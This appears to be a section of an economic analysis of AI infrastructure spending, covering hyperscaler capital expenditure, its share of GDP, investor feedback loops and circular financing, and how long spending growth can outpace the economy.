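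Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the previous quarter. Their forecasts for the whole year add up to $720–740 billion. Adding Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion for Oracle brings the total for the five companies to $785–805 billion. For Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, whose financial years match the calendar year, the October forecasts imply growth of about 90%.

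The four companies had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so their own forecasts leave roughly $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter. That would be barely more than they spent in the third quarter, when spending jumped. The forecasts may be too low, since in January they totalled only about $640 billion for 2026. Microsoft did cut its latest forecast by $5 billion, but because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

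The 2027 figure is much weaker evidence, because no company had issued a formal forecast for that year when Wachter and Wachter wrote. They estimated it from signs of each company's existing commitments. For Microsoft, the main sign was the value of leases it had signed but not yet started, which rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Because such leases start over several years, they indicate high spending but don't determine how much of it falls in 2027. TrendForce's more recent forecast of 60% growth for large cloud providers is well above the 44% in the table.

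Companies also define capital expenditure differently. Microsoft includes some leased equipment, and Meta includes repayments on certain leases, while the other three report only what they paid for property and equipment. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, but their total in Wachter and Wachter's table is $219 billion. A growth rate that combines one source's 2024 figure with another's 2026 figure could therefore be badly wrong.

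The five-firm total includes non-AI spending, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out smaller builders. xAI and four companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, including CoreWeave, together spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Including them raises the 2025 growth rate only from 69% to 72%.

### AI investment as a share of GDP

Wachter and Wachter calculate the five-firm totals as a share of US GDP: 0.6% for 2022, 1.2% for 2025, 2.4% for the 2026 forecast and 3.4% for the 2027 estimate. They note that the ratio is only approximate because it compares worldwide spending with one country's GDP.

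The size of the error depends on where the money goes. In estimating American spending on network equipment, Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of hyperscaler investment takes place in the United States. Removing non-AI spending makes a similar difference. Wachter and Wachter suggest treating the 2022 total as a baseline from before the boom, though some of it was already for AI. The 2026 forecast then gives quite different shares:

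| Spending counted | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All capital expenditure of the five firms | US GDP | 2.4% |
| The part in the United States (70%) | US GDP | 1.7% |
| The US part of the increase since 2022 | US GDP | 1.3% |
| All capital expenditure of the five firms | World GDP | About 0.7% |

AI spending can also add less to GDP than its size suggests, because some of it pays for imports. Statisticians calculate GDP as consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports, minus imports, which other countries produced. Suppose a company builds a data centre in Virginia for $100 million, and $60 million of that pays for servers made in Asia. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by only $40 million. Someone still has to finance the full $100 million, and it can be compared with GDP for scale, but most of it is not part of GDP.

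A ratio of AI investment to GDP therefore measures how large the spending is compared with the economy, not how much of the economy consists of AI investment. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US GDP in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Any estimate of this kind is too high if it does not subtract imported equipment.

Epoch AI avoids the geographical mismatch by starting from official US figures for data-centre construction and business investment in computers. Businesses also buy computers for purposes other than AI, so Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment as a share of GDP and attributes everything above that trend to AI. Official figures for network equipment combine data centres with ordinary telecoms, so it estimates the data-centre part from equipment makers' sales and market shares.

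This method has its own weakness, because nobody can observe what companies would have spent on computers without AI. If they paid for AI servers partly by delaying other purchases, the increase above the trend understates AI investment. Epoch AI found that computer investment has closely followed net imports of AI processors since mid-2023, which supports attributing the increase to AI. The match also suggests that much of the equipment comes from abroad and so adds little directly to US GDP.

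Estimates of how long AI spending can keep outgrowing the economy should count its full cost, including imports, since buyers have to pay for imported chips too. Whether to compare that spending with US or world GDP is harder to decide, because the hyperscalers earn money and raise funds around the world. Spending looks closer to its limit when compared with US GDP.

### How a training run can outgrow total compute

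Training costs have grown faster than laboratories' bills at OpenAI, and both have grown faster than hyperscalers' investment. This is possible only because the smaller sums have become larger shares of the bigger ones. For compute, the relation is:

compute of one run = share of the world's AI compute × the world's AI compute

The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the trend for frontier training compute is 5× a year. As with spending and price, the growth factors multiply: growth in training compute equals growth in the total stock times growth in the largest run's share of it. At those rates, the share has to grow by a factor of 5/3, or about 67%, each year. If the share stayed constant, training compute would grow 3× a year, the same rate as the total.

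A training run can use a larger share of the world's compute in a year by using a larger fraction of the chips or by running for longer. A run on 4% of all chips for three months uses 1% of the compute available that year, and extending it to six months doubles that share without adding chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the computing power of the machines used for frontier runs had grown 2.4× a year, only slightly faster than the 2.3× for all Nvidia chips. In those data, nearly all of the increase in share came from longer runs.

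The same reasoning applies to money. Using OpenAI's rate of 3× for a laboratory's bill and 1.7× for hyperscalers' investment, the growth in training costs splits into three factors:

3.5 = 1.17 (run's share of the laboratory's bill) × 1.76 (laboratory's bill relative to hyperscalers' investment) × 1.7 (hyperscalers' investment)

Nearly all of the growth beyond the industry's 1.7× comes from laboratories accounting for a larger share of the industry's spending. This split is rough because the rates cover different years. If we use Anthropic's 4× instead of 3×, the first factor falls to 0.88, which would mean training runs are a shrinking share of the laboratory's spending.

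Laboratories have had a lot of room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the working total at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Before then, hyperscalers' investment would have to speed up or the laboratories' growth would have to slow towards the world rate.

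## How investors' expectations drive AI spending

OpenAI spent nearly twice its revenue on computing in 2024, and investors covered the difference because they expected it to earn much more later. Growth in AI spending therefore depends on revenue forecasts, and the spending itself affects whether those forecasts come true.

### The feedback loop

OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* calls this process a "flywheel". It has five steps:

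1. Investors believe that more compute will produce better models and that better models will earn more, so they fund a laboratory.
2. The laboratory spends much of the money on compute.
3. It uses the compute to train better models.
4. The better models attract customers, and revenue rises.
5. Investors take the models and the revenue as confirmation, and offer more money.

OpenAI's recent finances fit this description. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's annualised revenue rose from roughly $6 billion to over $20 billion in 2025. In February 2026 it told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030 and expected revenue of $280 billion in that year. By April it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

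A laboratory's valuation affects how much compute it can afford. If the $852 billion includes the new money, the investors received about 14% of the company. At half that valuation, OpenAI would have had to give up 29% to raise the same sum.

OpenAI's spending grew about 170% a year from 2024 to 2026. Its plan implies slower growth, about 45% a year, if the $600 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and starts with the $50 billion the company expected to spend in 2026.

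The hyperscalers have so far paid for most of their investment from their own profits, so their spending depends more on what their managers expect. When Amazon announced that it would invest about $200 billion in 2026, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited strong demand and predicted strong long-term returns. But the asset manager AllianceBernstein warned in Advisor Perspectives that internal cash may not be enough after 2027. It expects spending to continue while companies can still sell shares and borrow, but says the investment cycle could reverse abruptly if investors decide that companies are asking for too much.

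Chip makers and laboratories also make forecasts that encourage others to invest. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects the industry to spend several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, has projected $3–4 trillion by 2030, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) treats as a total for 2025 to 2030 in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. AllianceBernstein cites an unnamed technology executive who thinks spending could reach $4 trillion in 2030 alone. These executives know the industry well, but their companies benefit when others believe the forecasts.

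Stock investors seem more optimistic about AI than lenders do. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, found that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. Some gap is natural, since shareholders gain more when a company does very well, while lenders only get their money back with interest.

### Soros's account of booms

Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, distinguishes two kinds of reflexive feedback between beliefs and events. Negative feedback, the more common kind, corrects mistakes. For example, a company that overestimates demand ends up with unsold goods and cuts production. Positive feedback pushes beliefs and events further in the direction they were already moving.

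In Soros's theory, a bubble needs both a real trend and a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of a house does not depend on how easily people can borrow. Lending raises house prices, which makes the loans look safer, so banks lend more. Similarly, bankers lending to developing countries in the 1970s judged them by ratios such as debt to GDP, but the lending itself improved those ratios.

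A typical bubble starts slowly and speeds up once people notice the trend. If the trend survives setbacks, both it and the misconception behind it grow stronger. Eventually many participants stop believing the misconception but carry on for a while, in what Soros calls a twilight period. The crash is usually faster than the boom because borrowers have to sell assets to repay their debts.

The real trend in AI is that more compute has produced better models, which researchers can test regardless of what investors believe. If investors have a misconception, it is more likely to be about revenue. They might assume that revenue will keep pace with spending, or that a supplier's sales show independent demand when the supplier is funding its customers.

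AI spending can be reflexive without being a bubble. Soros accepts that feedback sometimes brings beliefs and reality closer together. For example, a laboratory may use investors' money to build a better product and earn the revenue they hoped for. The theory is also hard to test, and Soros admits that it is "pseudo-scientific" by the standards of the philosopher Karl Popper, who required scientific theories to make predictions that could prove them wrong. The theory explains how a spending trend can reverse, but Soros adds in a conference paper that nobody can predict exactly when positive feedback will turn negative.

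### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money for AI laboratories comes from companies that sell them computing. The BIS calls this circular financing. A chip maker or hyperscaler buys shares in a laboratory or a smaller cloud company, which commits to buying chips or computing power for several years.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker gets its cash back and reports $10 billion of revenue. In effect, it has traded chips that cost it $4 billion for shares in the laboratory. This may be a good bargain, especially if its profit margins are high. But the revenue is evidence only of the chip maker's own confidence in the laboratory, since no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

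Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI's 2026 funding round, and Nvidia put in $30 billion. Together they account for about two thirds of the round's $122 billion total. However, $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If that money is left out of the total, the two suppliers' share is 52%.

OpenAI secured 5 gigawatts of computing capacity in its deal with Nvidia, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion in New Funding to Fuel Global AI Scaling*. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $190 billion to build, more than six times what Nvidia invested, so most of the money must come from elsewhere, including future customers.

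The same loop affects forecasts of hyperscalers' spending. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 investment partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use 7 gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips. Amazon has invested in both companies, so it is helping to fund the customers whose orders justify its data centres.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that circular financing also raises valuations. In its account, a hyperscaler invests in a laboratory, the laboratory spends the money on the hyperscaler's cloud, and the higher cost of training then justifies a higher valuation in the next funding round. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion in April 2022 to $15 billion after Amazon first invested in September 2023. The timing fits this account, but Anthropic's models were also improving, so the timing cannot show how much of the increase came from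 circular financing.

Estimates of the total are unreliable. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) warns that popular totals of $800 billion to $1.15 trillion combine signed contracts with announcements and letters of intent, which are much easier to abandon. The paper also argues that financing based on confidence makes downturns worse. If demand falls short of expectations, suppliers have less money to invest in their customers when those customers most need it.

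### An exponential that stops without warning

A simple model with invented numbers shows why past growth gives little warning of such a change. Laboratories triple their spending each funding round as long as yearly revenue covers at least half of current spending. Revenue grows 2.5-fold per round. Spending and revenue both start at 1, so coverage starts at 100%.

| Completed rounds | Spending | Revenue | Coverage |
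|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 83% |
| 2 | 9 | 6.3 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 | 15.6 | 58% |
| 4 | 81 | 39.1 | 48% |

Spending grows exactly exponentially through the fourth round. Coverage is then below half, and investors refuse to pay for another tripling. Farmer and Lafond's method for forecasting unit costs estimates future errors from past fluctuations around the trend. This series has no fluctuations, so the method would predict no error, even just before the growth stops.

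The number of rounds depends on revenue and on investors' patience, neither of which appears in the spending data. Coverage after n rounds is (revenue growth ÷ spending growth)ⁿ. With spending still tripling, this gives:

| Revenue growth per round | Lowest coverage investors accept | Rounds until coverage is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2.5× | 2/3 | 3 |
| 2.5× | 1/2 | 4 |
| 2.5× | 1/3 | 7 |
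| 2.8× | 1/2 | 11 |
| 3× | 1/2 | Never |

Small differences in revenue growth greatly affect how long the trend lasts. Raising growth from 2.5× to 2.8× moves the end of the trend from the fourth round to the eleventh.

The model also allows very different outcomes after the last tripling. If revenue grows another 2.5-fold and investors still accept 50% coverage, spending can rise 2.4-fold in the next round, only slightly below the trend. If revenue stays flat and worried investors demand full coverage, spending has to fall by 52%.

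OpenAI's figures do not yet show the fall in coverage that occurs in the model. Its annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6 billion, or 38% of what it spent on compute in 2025. A year later, its revenue was just over $20 billion, or about 40% of the $50 billion it expected to spend in 2026. Investors were evidently willing to accept coverage of less than half, at least while revenue was growing as fast as planned spending.

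### What the spending implies if managers are right

High spending might also reflect information that outsiders lack. The hyperscalers can see their own order books and how customers use their services, and they lose a lot of money if they overbuild. Wachter and Wachter therefore infer from investment data how much more productive these companies must expect AI to be.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. A sector's output depends on its productivity, z, and its capital, K:

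output = z^(1−α) × K^α

The model sets α, capital's share, to one third. Each added unit of capital raises output by less than the last, so a company stops investing when one more dollar of equipment would earn only its required return plus depreciation. In this model, if productivity rises by some factor, the amount of capital companies want rises by the same factor. An observer who knows that amount can then infer the productivity companies expect.

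The five largest hyperscalers invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced equipment that had worn out or become obsolete, and that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year. The existing stock was then worth $620 billion (155 ÷ 0.25). Investment from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, including forecasts. If G is the increase in productivity, and companies adjust fully in the first year, the total has three parts:

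- replacing worn-out equipment in the first year: 0.25 × 620
- expanding the stock to its new size: (G − 1) × 620
- replacing equipment in the next three years: 3 × 0.25 × G × 620

Setting the sum equal to 2,452 gives G = 2.69. In other words, the spending makes sense if AI-sector productivity has risen about 2.7-fold.

This calculation depends on the depreciation rate but not on the required return, which cancels out. If depreciation were 15% a year instead of 25%, G would be about 2.2. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion was also a forecast or estimate when Wachter and Wachter did the calculation. If investment in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, G would be about 2.4.

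In the model, the AI sector accounted for about 3% of output before the boom, so a 2.7-fold increase adds roughly 5% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP growth by 2030 | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20 points | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58 points | 39% |

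Only the 5 points come directly from the investment data. The higher figures depend on the assumed chance of more jumps, which the researchers set at 50% to represent maximum uncertainty. Even the lowest figure is large compared with some other estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu studied which tasks AI could take over and estimated that it would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 points over ten years.

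The inference works only if managers are right on average. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that it measures the productivity jump managers believe has happened, and that managers could be collectively too optimistic. If so, the calculation would measure the size of their mistake. Managers could also be too cautious, in which case it would underestimate the gain. Since the calculation assumes the investment is justified, it isn't evidence that the boom will last.

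The five companies' plans also imply very different expectations when the calculation is applied to each separately, with productivity jumps of 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Amazon's figure may be low partly because its 2022 spending included many warehouses. But part of the spread probably reflects the companies' hopes of taking customers from one another, which cannot all be met.

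### Why companies may invest too much together

Competition can cause too much investment even if every company understands the technology correctly. In a textbook contest for a market worth $100 billion, each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With two companies, each does best by spending $25 billion if the other does the same, for a total of $50 billion. With five, each spends $16 billion, for a total of $80 billion. Each extra dollar a company spends reduces its rivals' chances of winning, and the company ignores that loss when it decides what to spend.

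*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) builds a richer model of this kind, in which investment also makes the technology more useful. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, it estimates that AI companies are investing about 1.5 times the efficient amount, and about three times where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra customers.

In the model, companies also commit early to gain a head start and use debt and circular financing, which makes a collapse more likely. AI hardware has few other uses, so if several companies have to sell it at once, its price falls and lenders lose more. The BIS used the model to estimate the industry's total surplus, which is revenue minus investment and debt payments. The surplus shrinks as investment rises and could become negative if AI proves half as productive as expected.

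Overinvestment on this scale would greatly reduce the productivity gain that Wachter and Wachter infer. If companies spent 1.5 times the efficient amount from 2024 to 2027, only about $1,635 billion of the investment would reflect expected productivity, and G would fall from 2.7 to 1.9. If they spent three times the efficient amount, G would be about 1.2. Combining the two models this way is crude, because they define efficient investment differently, but it shows that the inferred gain depends heavily on whether companies are racing.

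A race can also make companies respond less to bad news. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which companies may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so each might as well try to win. This reasoning applies less to ordinary financial losses, which an investor can avoid by staying out. Managers might therefore want to continue after their lenders have decided to stop.

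### The $25 trillion optimum

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a third model, suggests that the world is investing far too little in AI. It simulates how investment in chips and research leads to more capable AI, which automates work and raises output. People then reinvest some of that output. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each point to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

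Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output. That is about 66 times what the five hyperscalers invested that year. The world's workers earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of what they are paid for. Bringing full automation forward by even one year could therefore be worth an enormous investment.

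Potlogea and Ho discuss several reasons why real investors invest less than the planner would. AI companies receive only part of the benefit of their research, but allowing for this barely changes the model's 2025 figure. Uncertainty matters more. When they also assume a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, the best level of investment falls to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. Investors may also expect regulation, high taxes or expensive robots, or may be too cautious.

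The model itself could also be wrong. With its default settings, it predicts 23% economic growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The $25 trillion figure comes from the same simulation, so it deserves similar doubt. The simulation shows that enormous spending could make sense if full automation were close and achievable, but it is poor evidence that investors will spend that much.

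In another article, Epoch AI calls the $25 trillion result dubious and argues that investors would rather spend in stages. They might pay for a tenfold increase in compute, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to continue. When OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

Spending in stages limits the loss from a mistake, but the stages are getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, the time between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months, building a large data centre one to three years, and building a new chip factory four to five. If a company triples its spending every year and each project takes two years, it will be spending nine times as much by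 the time it learns whether the first project paid off. Longer lead times could therefore slow growth, as Epoch AI expects, or increase the losses from mistakes if companies don't wait for results.

### Why chip targets were easier to check

Moore's law was also partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, but chipmakers could test much of it before selling anything. If a roadmap called for a transistor of a certain size by a certain year, engineers could make test wafers and measure how many transistors worked and how much current leaked through them. Confidence could lead to funding for more attempts, but it couldn't make a failing process work, as Intel found during its long delay at 10 nm.

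Researchers can test the belief that more compute produces a better model by training one and measuring its performance. Nobody can run an equivalent test of the other belief behind AI spending, which concerns the revenue a laboratory will earn in 2030, because that revenue depends on what future customers will pay and what competitors will charge.

Contracts provide only a partial check. OpenAI's reported agreement to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years is valuable to Oracle only if OpenAI can pay, which depends on the same uncertain revenue. OpenAI earlier spoke of more than $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments but now plans to spend $600 billion by 2030. The figures may cover different periods, but the gap shows why announced commitments are weak evidence of future spending. Accurate usage figures are better evidence, but investors in 1990s fibre-optic networks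 relied on false claims about internet traffic.

Epoch AI suggests that better benchmarks could eventually predict a model's economic value before its release. Investors could then judge a project earlier, much as chipmakers judged a manufacturing process from test wafers. But benchmarks measure a model's capability and don't account for competition, which may force two laboratories with equally capable models to cut their prices.

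## How long AI spending can outgrow the economy

Investors can end a spending trend at any time by losing confidence. Even if they never do, the trend has to end once AI spending reaches the largest share of GDP that people are willing to give it. When that happens depends on that limit, today's share, and the growth rates of AI spending and GDP.

### The ceiling formula

Each year, spending's share of GDP changes by the growth factor of spending divided by the growth factor of GDP. The number of years until the share reaches a ceiling is therefore:

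t = ln(ceiling share ÷ present share) ÷ (ln spending growth − ln GDP growth)

Growth here means a yearly factor, so 3% growth is 1.03.

Suppose the largest training run cost $500 million at the start of 2026, with costs growing 3.5× a year and GDP growing 3%. US GDP is about $31.5 trillion, so 1% of it is $315 billion, or 630 times the cost of that run. The natural logarithm of 630 is 6.45, and the difference between the logarithmic growth rates of cost and GDP is 1.25 − 0.03, or 1.22 a year. Dividing 6.45 by 1.22 gives 5.3 years, so the largest run would reach 1% of GDP in the spring of 2031.

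Raising the ceiling tenfold, to 10% of GDP, adds only ln(10) ÷ 1.22, or 1.9 years. Errors in the starting figure matter little for the same reason. If the largest run really cost $1 billion, the date would move forward by seven months. The growth rate of spending matters much more:

| Ceiling for one training run | Costs grow 2.4× a year | 3.5× | 4.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of US GDP ($31.5 billion) | 4.9 years | 3.4 years | 2.8 years |
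| 1% ($315 billion) | 7.6 years | 5.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 10% ($3.15 trillion) | 10.3 years | 7.2 years | 5.9 years |

These are amortised costs, and the machines used to train GPT-4 cost about twenty times as much as the training run. At that ratio, a run costing 1% of GDP would need machines worth 20% of GDP, and the cost of the machines for a single run would pass 1% of GDP in only 2.8 years. The owners can also use the machines for other work, so they don't have to recover the full cost from one run.

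The hyperscalers' total investment grows more slowly than training costs but is already much closer to any ceiling. Their capital expenditure in 2026 equals about 2.4% of US GDP. At 70% growth a year, it would reach 10% after 2.8 years, in 2029. At 44%, the rate Wachter and Wachter estimated for 2027, it would take 4.3 years. The same spending is about 0.7% of world GDP, and at 70% growth it would take 5.3 years to reach 10%.

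The industry's total spending will therefore probably reach its limit before the cost of a single training run does. After that, training budgets could grow faster than the economy only by taking a larger share of the industry's spending.

### How high the ceiling could be

The usual ceiling of 1% of GDP comes from large public programmes, but writers disagree about what those programmes cost. Carey put the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 1% of US GDP by dividing three years of spending by one year's GDP. Epoch AI puts peak annual spending at 0.4% of GDP for the project and 0.8% for NASA during the Apollo moon programme. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, give 2.2% for Apollo alone, which is almost certainly a mistake. By Carey's figures, NASA spent $4.5 billion in 1966, when GDP was $815 billion, so the whole agency's spending was about 0.55% of GDP.

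Military spending has gone much higher. The United States spent 15% of its GDP on defence in 1952, during the Korean War, and nuclear weapons averaged 30% of its defence spending from 1947 to 1952. Carey multiplies these two figures to estimate that nuclear weapons took 4.5% of GDP, although this combines a six-year average with a figure for a single year.

| Precedent | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
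| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| NASA, peak of Apollo | 0.55% to 0.8% |
| Nuclear weapons, early 1950s | Up to about 4.5% |
| All defence, 1952 | 15% |

The hyperscalers already spend about three times NASA's peak share of the economy, so the shares reached by Apollo and the Manhattan Project cannot be ceilings for the whole industry. If the industry's spending grew 70% a year, it would pass the nuclear-weapons share in a little over a year and the 1952 defence share in under four.

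None of these programmes had to make a profit. A government can tax people to pay for something it considers necessary for survival, while a company has to persuade investors that customers will eventually pay. The limit on private spending could therefore be far lower than the limit on wartime spending, unless AI earns enough to justify more. In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, Martens (2024) suggests that rivalry between the United States and China could keep spending going after it stops making economic sense. Governments might then pay for some of it, which would make the military precedents more relevant.

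Total investment sets a looser upper limit. About 27% of world GDP goes into investment, including houses, roads and factories. Even if all other investment stopped, AI spending could exceed that share only if people consumed less.

A national project on the scale of NASA at its peak would also put AI training only about two years ahead of the existing trend. Epoch AI calculated that spending the same share of the economy today, $244 billion a year for three years, would pay for a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 6,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

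### What happened after earlier forecasts

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) described the compute trend that several of these forecasts extended. It noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. But if costs had grown at the rate Carey calculated from the same trend, the cost of a $10 million experiment would have risen to $1 trillion within about seven years.

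Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, and estimated its cost at about $10 million. Costs would reach a ceiling of $20 billion for private companies, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, and costs would reach that limit in five to six years. Even hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected would add only three or four years. The trend could continue much beyond a decade only if the economy grew tenfold every year.

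The trend broke long before costs approached either ceiling. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute of the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days of compute (one petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), and GPT-3 used about 3,640 in 2020. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing $0.2–1.5 billion. GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars, so affordability in Carey's sense cannot explain the break.

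Lohn and Musser, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the same trend in 2022. They priced computation at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, and estimated that a model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026.

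Cheaper computation hardly changed the result. Costs would pass GDP in November 2026 if the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest and might already have broken. They were right about the break, but they also expected later progress to depend less on increasing compute. Compute kept growing about 5× a year, which is slower than the old trend's 11× but still enough to compound to a factor of thousands.

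Ajeya Cotra made a longer-term forecast in a 2020 draft report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra capped the cost of a training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP, citing megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Cotra expected budgets to rise quickly to about $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years. At that rate, with 3% GDP growth, spending would reach the cap in the early 2040s.

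| Forecast | Ceiling for one run | When costs would reach it | Most expensive run around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, private companies | $20 billion | 2022 to early 2023 | $40 million |
| Carey, US government | $200 billion | 2023 to 2024 | $120–200 million |
| Lohn and Musser | US GDP | June 2026 | About $500 million |
| Cotra | 1% of GDP | Early 2040s | Not yet known |

Cotra's forecast for 2025 was about double the actual figure, which is close for a forecast of this kind. It is less clear whether growth has slowed since, as Cotra expected. The record cost of a single training run hardly changed between mid-2025 and mid-2026, although many estimates are missing. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 3× a year for OpenAI and 4× for Anthropic, far above Cotra's 1.4×. If training budgets grow as fast as total compute spending, they will reach Cotra's ceiling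 about ten years earlier than she forecast.

Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, extrapolated from the slower growth rate that Cottier and colleagues had measured, about 2.5× a year. At that rate, a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. If five companies each built their own infrastructure, their total investment would be $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion in 2035. Martens describes these totals as 7% and 160% of world GDP. The 2030 total is 7% of world investment, or about 1.7% of GDP, so the share of GDP would rise even more steeply over those five years than Martens describes.

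Martens also estimated how much AI investment the economy could support. If $1 trillion of investment raised productivity by 3% in nine tenths of the economy, output would rise 2.7%. To recover the $1 trillion, AI companies would need an economy of $37 trillion if they captured the whole gain, or about $74 trillion if they captured half. The advanced economies together produce about $75 trillion, so Martens called $1 trillion a credible choke point.

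This calculation counts only one year of benefits. A lasting rise in productivity adds to output every year, so if the equipment stayed useful for three years, an economy a third as large would be enough. AI capital expenditure has also grown to nearly $1 trillion a year without stopping, although that doesn't show the investment will pay off.

### Could AI raise the ceiling?

All these calculations assume that the economy grows at its usual pace. If AI makes the economy much larger, a fixed share of GDP becomes a larger sum, and the spending partly pays for its own continuation. The formula shows how much faster GDP would have to grow to make a difference:

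| GDP growth per year | One run at 3.5×, to 1% of GDP | Hyperscalers at 1.7×, to 10% | Hyperscalers at 1.44×, to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.3 years | 2.8 years | 4.3 years |
| 10% | 5.6 years | 3.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 30% | 6.5 years | 5.3 years | 14 years |

For training runs, even 10% annual GDP growth delays the ceiling by less than four months. A one-year delay would require GDP growth of about 25% a year, and doubling the time to the ceiling would require about 90%. The hyperscalers' total is more sensitive to GDP growth because it grows more slowly, but 10% GDP growth still adds only about half a year at the faster rate of spending growth and one year at the slower rate.

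A one-time gain in output matters even less. Martens cites an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that AI will raise productivity by nearly 10% over a decade. If the whole gain came at once, it would delay the ceiling for training runs by one month. In Wachter and Wachter's most optimistic scenario, output is 58% higher by 2030, which would delay the ceiling by four to five months.

The economist William Nordhaus tested a more extreme possibility, in which cheap computing takes over so much of the economy that growth keeps accelerating. Martens reports that Nordhaus found computing's share of capital was rising, but so slowly that any such acceleration was at least a century away. The data predate the current AI boom, and investment in AI has since grown much faster. So far, though, the growth has been in spending, and large gains in output are still mostly a forecast.

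AI could also raise the share of GDP that can be spent on it. If AI did half the work in the economy, there would be no reason to limit investment in it to 1% or even 10% of GDP. But even if the ceiling were 30%, more than the world now invests in everything, training runs would reach it only 2.8 years later than they would reach a 1% ceiling. Hyperscalers' spending could grow 70% a year for five years instead of 2.8.

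### Growth after the bend

If spending reaches its ceiling and then grows with GDP at 3% a year, while performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49× a year, compute would grow by 1.03 × 1.49, or about 1.5× a year, compared with 5× now. It would double every 19 months instead of every five months, and over five years it would grow about 9× instead of about 3,000×.

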